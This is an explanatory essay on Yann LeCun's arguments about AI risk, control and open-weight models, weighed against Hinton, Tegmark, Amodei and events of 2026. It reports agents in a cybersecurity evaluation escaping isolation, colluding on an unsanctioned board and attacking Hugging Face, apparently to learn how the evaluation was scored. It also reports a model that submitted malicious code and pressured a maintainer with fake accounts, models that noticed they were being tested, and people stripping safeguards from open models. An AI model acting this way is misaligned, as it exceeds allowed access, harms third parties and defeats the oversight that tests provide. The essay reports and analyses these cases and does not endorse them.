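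Hinton expected superintelligent systems to become extremely good at deceiving people, which could let an unsafe machine pass its tests in a sandbox. Such a machine could also do damage without a body. Synced quotes his example of someone who wants to invade a building in Washington and only has to persuade other people that they are saving democracy by doing it. LeCun's method of training safety costs is also vulnerable to deception, because it relies on people to rate what the machine does.

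Russell doubted that people would stop. He told the forum that technology companies were in seemingly unconstrained competition and had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. He said humans might lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs.

### Control by the less intelligent

Hinton said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled much more intelligent ones. LeCun answered this most directly in 2026, when he told Manyika that people would work with AI as a professor works with doctoral students. The systems might be better at research than their supervisors, he said, but "we will still be their boss", and people would continue to decide what the systems worked on.

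Professors do manage students who are cleverer than they are, but the example does not cover the case that worried Hinton, because the gap in intelligence is small, the student wants a degree, and both live under the same laws. For that case, LeCun has to rely on the machine's objectives, and therefore on solving the engineering problem that Byrnes describes.

Tegmark wanted a stronger assurance and was hopeful about getting one. He worked on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks do what they do. He proposed training a network, extracting what it had learned, and rewriting that knowledge as a program with a mathematical proof that it behaves as required. Computers would run only programs that had such a proof. A superintelligent machine could write the proof, and people could check it with a short program they fully understood, because checking a proof is much easier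 than finding one.

Checking the proofs is realistic, as the computer-checked mathematics of 2026 confirms. Extraction is much harder. In one of Tegmark's own examples, a network learned to do addition that starts again from zero at 59 by arranging the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock. Extracting everything a large language model knows is a much larger task. A proof also shows only that a program meets its written specification. If the specification doesn't forbid blocking fire exits, a robot running a proven program can still block them.

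### The Munk Debate

LeCun repeated the turbojet argument shortly before he debated Tegmark in Toronto. Byrnes, in *Munk AI debate*, thought the two sides often argued past each other. LeCun held that there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that someone would solve it. Byrnes compared the risk to that of a fire spreading through a city. An outside observer can say that this rarely happens, but the fire chief has to treat the possibility as extremely serious, because the fire service is one of the reasons it rarely happens.

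By Byrnes's account, LeCun accepted that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not through language models. His debate partner, Melanie Mitchell, thought that dangerous AI would not come in the foreseeable future and that LeCun's own programme would fail too. They opposed the motion for nearly opposite reasons. Because LeCun was not relying on human-level AI being far away, his position depended far more than hers on whether his safety design would work.

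Tegmark also told The Hub about a danger that no guardrail inside a machine would remove. Companies that let AI make their decisions may outcompete those that do not, and the same could happen to armies and governments. People could end up with little control over events even if every system obeyed its owner. LeCun's remark that people will remain the boss depends on their wanting to keep making the decisions and being able to do so without losing to competitors.

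### The agent incidents of 2026

LeCun conceded in Beijing that if superintelligent AI turned out to be an autoregressive language model, "then of course we should be scared", because people cannot control such systems. He also told The Hub that they were "intrinsically unsafe". This did not worry him, because he expected people to abandon the models within five years.

Developers have instead turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks on computers, and LeCun has become more relaxed. Forlini's (2026) headline is *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: 'AI domination of humanity is science fiction'"), also reports that he said developers can fine-tune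 language models not to give dangerous answers.

That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 talk in Beijing, where he said there was basically no way to ensure that a language model's output was safe. He also told Manyika that fine-tuning covers common questions but always leaves a long tail of others. He can still argue that imperfect control is good enough for systems of limited intelligence, but then his lack of concern depends on the models staying limited, and no longer on people giving them up.

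The incidents of 2026 tested this claim. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

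*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed the year's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. In Seoul he said that such incidents had mainly exposed weak safeguards, which better architecture and safety engineering could fix, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) ("Turing laureate Yann LeCun: AI's next breakthrough will come from world models, and engineering can control the risk of losing control"). This is a reasonable account of how the agents got out, and nothing resembling a takeover followed. But in 2023 he had expected the sandbox to keep early mistakes from doing harm. The agents' apparent interest in the scoring is also awkward for his argument, because his own machines would be built to achieve good scores.

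Another incident gives his design more support. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Its researchers then replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model about attacking separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful.

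The model could recognise the harm, but its judgement did not govern its actions. LeCun's guardrail costs are meant to prevent this by scoring every plan for harm before the machine acts. Nobody has built a system as capable as Mythos with these costs, so it is unknown whether they would work. Testing might not settle the question, because newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replays but also said more often that they were being tested.

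## The case for open models, in Beijing and since

LeCun has become a leading defender of open models, whose trained weights (the numbers a network learns) anyone can download. He did not argue for them in Beijing, where he mentioned only in passing that LLaMA was open source. He then mentioned Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA, but did not point out that it showed what outsiders could do with a published model. Neither Synced's account of the talk nor PingWest's summary includes any further comment from him on the subject.

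LLaMA was not open source by the usual definition, although LeCun used the term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, requires a licence to allow use for any purpose. Meta had released LLaMA in February 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research, and sent the weights only to applicants it approved. Within about a week somebody leaked them on the forum 4chan. By June anyone could find a copy, but a company that built a product on one was breaking Meta's terms. Meta had published the code for running the model under an open-source licence, which may explain LeCun's wording. In July 2023 it allowed commercial use of the next version, Llama 2, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users still had to ask permission, so the dispute over the label continued.

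### Openness at the conference

Other speakers in Beijing said more about openness. After the opening ceremony Huang Tiejun, the head of BAAI, announced the public release of its WuDao 3.0 family of language and vision models. It included the Aquila language models, trained on Chinese and English text, with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. According to Synced, Huang said that no single institution or company should monopolise large models, and that countries urgently needed to build the underlying systems together. LeCun has said much the same elsewhere.

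China Policy reports that BAAI released Aquila under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and called it the first open-source language model to combine commercial licensing with compliance with local data requirements. It added that BAAI had not released the training data and that it was unclear which requirements BAAI meant. The term "open-source" therefore fits Aquila better than LLaMA, though still not fully.

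Altman told the safety forum that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its work on safety, but he did not say which models or when, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025.

Tegmark raised the main objection to openness about an hour after LeCun spoke. He said that controlling AI required engineers to make each system do what its owner wanted, and society to make sure that owners wanted acceptable things. If people solved only the first problem and then made very powerful AI "widely available", he said, a terrorist or anyone else who wanted to take over the world could use it. Solving the first problem alone makes this danger worse, because the AI would also do what a malicious owner wanted.

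He wanted developers of the most powerful systems to satisfy expert reviewers before release, as makers of new medicines do, and said such reviews had not destroyed innovation in biotechnology. He did not ask for a ban on open models, and reviewers could approve an open release under such a scheme.

### LeCun's arguments

LeCun had defended open models before the conference, telling the *New York Times* in May 2023 that the open platform would win. He argued for them again in Paris four days after his Beijing talk, and more fully before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) said that open release would help with both safety and access, because outsiders could test a published model and openly fix its weaknesses, and businesses could use tools they could not afford to build. He also said that this "doesn't mean that every model can or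 should be open sourced".

The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked LeCun for evidence of the safety benefit of open models on 8 July 2025, in a video interview for the AI for Good summit in Geneva. LeCun answered that the internet runs on open-source software because more people inspect it and fix its bugs sooner, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He added that academics had been able to study AI safety because some models were open.

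His point about research is the stronger of the two. A programmer can see a mistake in a line of code, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights, and a repair does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. But researchers learn a great deal from having the weights, and Tegmark gave a good example in his own Beijing lecture. A team in Boston had found how a GPT model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and edited the weights until the model placed the tower in Rome. The team could do this because it worked on models with public weights. A developer can also give weights to selected researchers without publishing them, as Meta first tried to do with LLaMA, but the leak showed how hard it is to restrict access this way.

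LeCun also argues that openness speeds up progress. He told Thompson that the Chinese company DeepSeek had learned from LLaMA, and that Meta had then learned "a few tricks" from DeepSeek and from Qwen, a Chinese family of models. In his view, closing Western research would slow Western researchers down and only delay their ideas from reaching China. Thompson saw a contradiction between wanting the West to lead and letting Chinese engineers study LLaMA. LeCun replied that China had excellent scientists of its own, and that what mattered was how fast a country could turn shared ideas into products, which Silicon Valley did better. He also called the first LLaMA a French model, because 12 of the 13 people who built it worked in Paris.

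That position was looser than his prediction to the senators that open release would let Americans improve foundation models faster than potential adversaries could build on them. According to the transcript of the same hearing, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the chairman, Mark Warner, had already warned that publishing weights and code helped foreign governments as well as startups and university researchers.

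LeCun told Thompson that another reason mattered more. He expects AI assistants to supply people's entire "digital diet", so if a few companies in California and China own the assistants, those companies will influence which languages, values and political opinions people encounter. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. He repeated this argument at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, in a speech that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun says he had presented it to the UN Security Council about 18 months earlier.

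Open weights only partly achieve this. A government can adapt a downloaded model to its own language, but somebody else has already chosen the training data and design. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition, makes this criticism itself, and in 2026 it launched Project Tapestry with LeCun as its chief science adviser. Partners would train a shared model on their own data and computers and exchange only its parameters, so no country would have to hand over its archives. LeCun believes such a model could outperform proprietary ones, but nobody has shown this yet.

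His most combative argument is about motives. In a reply to Tegmark on X on 29 October 2023, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In the same post, quoted by DailyAI, he said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. Love (2023) reports in *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* that LeCun considered control by a few companies the real catastrophe.

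A company can profit from a warning that is true, so this argument cannot show that the danger is small. It also applies to Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, which stood to gain if outside developers built on its models. But the argument gives lawmakers a good reason to check whether a proposed rule would burden small open developers more than the companies asking for it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

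In a post included in a collection on Hugging Face, LeCun complained that Tegmark treated existential risk and open-source AI as unconnected questions. LeCun was right to connect them, because his case for openness depends on his low estimate of the risk. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or switch it off, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. That loss of control may be worth accepting for the sake of competition and research if the worst outcome is more phishing and misinformation, the examples LeCun gave the senators. But a single mistaken release might outweigh all the benefits if one misused model could start a pandemic.

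LeCun's low estimate rests partly on his belief that language models will stay limited and partly on his plan to give future machines guardrail costs. Openness undermines the plan, because anyone who downloads such a machine can delete its guardrails or set their weight to zero. His design would make this easier because it keeps the guardrails in a separate module. LeCun could publish the world model and keep the complete system closed, consistent with his remark to the senators, but then his most capable machines would not be open.

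People already remove safeguards from language models. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also describes an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer had reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

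Misuse of this kind does not require superintelligence. The chairmen's main example is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals will use open models for serious attacks, though it does not show whether a closed model would have stopped this one.

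LeCun does not accept that such dangers justify restrictions. He told the UN audience that fears about cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons were "very widely overstated", and compared limits on AI to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century, which he called "medieval obscurantism". He gave no evidence about either kind of attack. The comparison also leaves out a change since 2023, which is that AI agents can now do much of the work of breaking into a bank, while a book can only explain how.

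American technology companies gave a better reply in July 2026, in an open letter published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month ran on closed models, which supports the last point. But OpenAI could retrain or withdraw the model afterwards, which a developer can't do with weights that others have already downloaded.

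Amodei answered the letter in a post published by Anthropic. He agreed that open models spread access and strengthen competition, but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign takes years even in the best case. LeCun's argument is stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it within days. Amodei wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and use the results to decide whether to release them. This resembles the review that Tegmark had proposed in Beijing. For an open model, testers would have to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards.

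Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That answers the charge of seeking a ban, but not the wider charge of regulatory capture, since mandatory tests could also favour large companies. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. Such exemptions would remove much of the large companies' advantage.

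### The dispute of 2026

The letter was a response to Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026 by Moonshot AI of Beijing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models. In Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), one American founder warned that restrictions would instantly kill "hundreds of companies".

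The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August. The August list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI and Google, so two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused in 2023 had now publicly endorsed open models. Neither Anthropic nor LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is on the list.

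The signatures do not show that the signatories had changed their minds about open models. Days before the letter appeared, an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor. Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone opposing a ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that open models run on, and companies that build on other people's models want those models to be cheap.

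The letter also does not commit any signatory to publishing its own best models, which matters most in Meta's case. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and LeCun left at the end of that year. LeCun told the UN audience that he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important part in the shared global model, but "that didn't quite fly".

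VKTR reports that AMI Labs has promised to publish its findings and release substantial parts of its code. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) simply calls the company open source. But code without trained weights would not make its models open in the sense LeCun defends.

By November the argument in Congress was mostly about whose open models Americans should use. In September, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Their 12 recommendations included an American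 open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

LeCun correctly predicted that industry would build on open models. Companies adopted them for the reasons he had given, that they were cheap, adaptable and good enough. But he had also told the senators that openness would keep the United States ahead. The strongest American models are closed, and the chairmen found that the country "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance buyers want.

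His later claim, that closing research would only delay the spread of ideas, has held up better. The chairmen say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of closed American models and copy their abilities. If so, secrecy did not prevent the copying. Chinese progress would also be weaker evidence for the benefits of openness, because some of it would have come from closed models.

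LeCun had warned that a few companies in California and China would control AI if governments regulated open models out of existence. Governments have not done so, yet most of the leading models still come from the United States and China. His concern about dependence looked more practical in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. No government can withdraw a model that people abroad have already downloaded. That worries Amodei, but it protects those users' access to the version they have. The House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as Llama 2's did, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

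LeCun told Thompson in 2025 that AI would resemble operating systems, with one or two dominant open platforms, like Linux, and a few proprietary ones in niche markets. Thompson had asked about the next three to five years, so the forecast extends to sometime between 2028 and 2030. So far, several Chinese developers are competing to supply the open models, and proprietary models are used well beyond niche markets.
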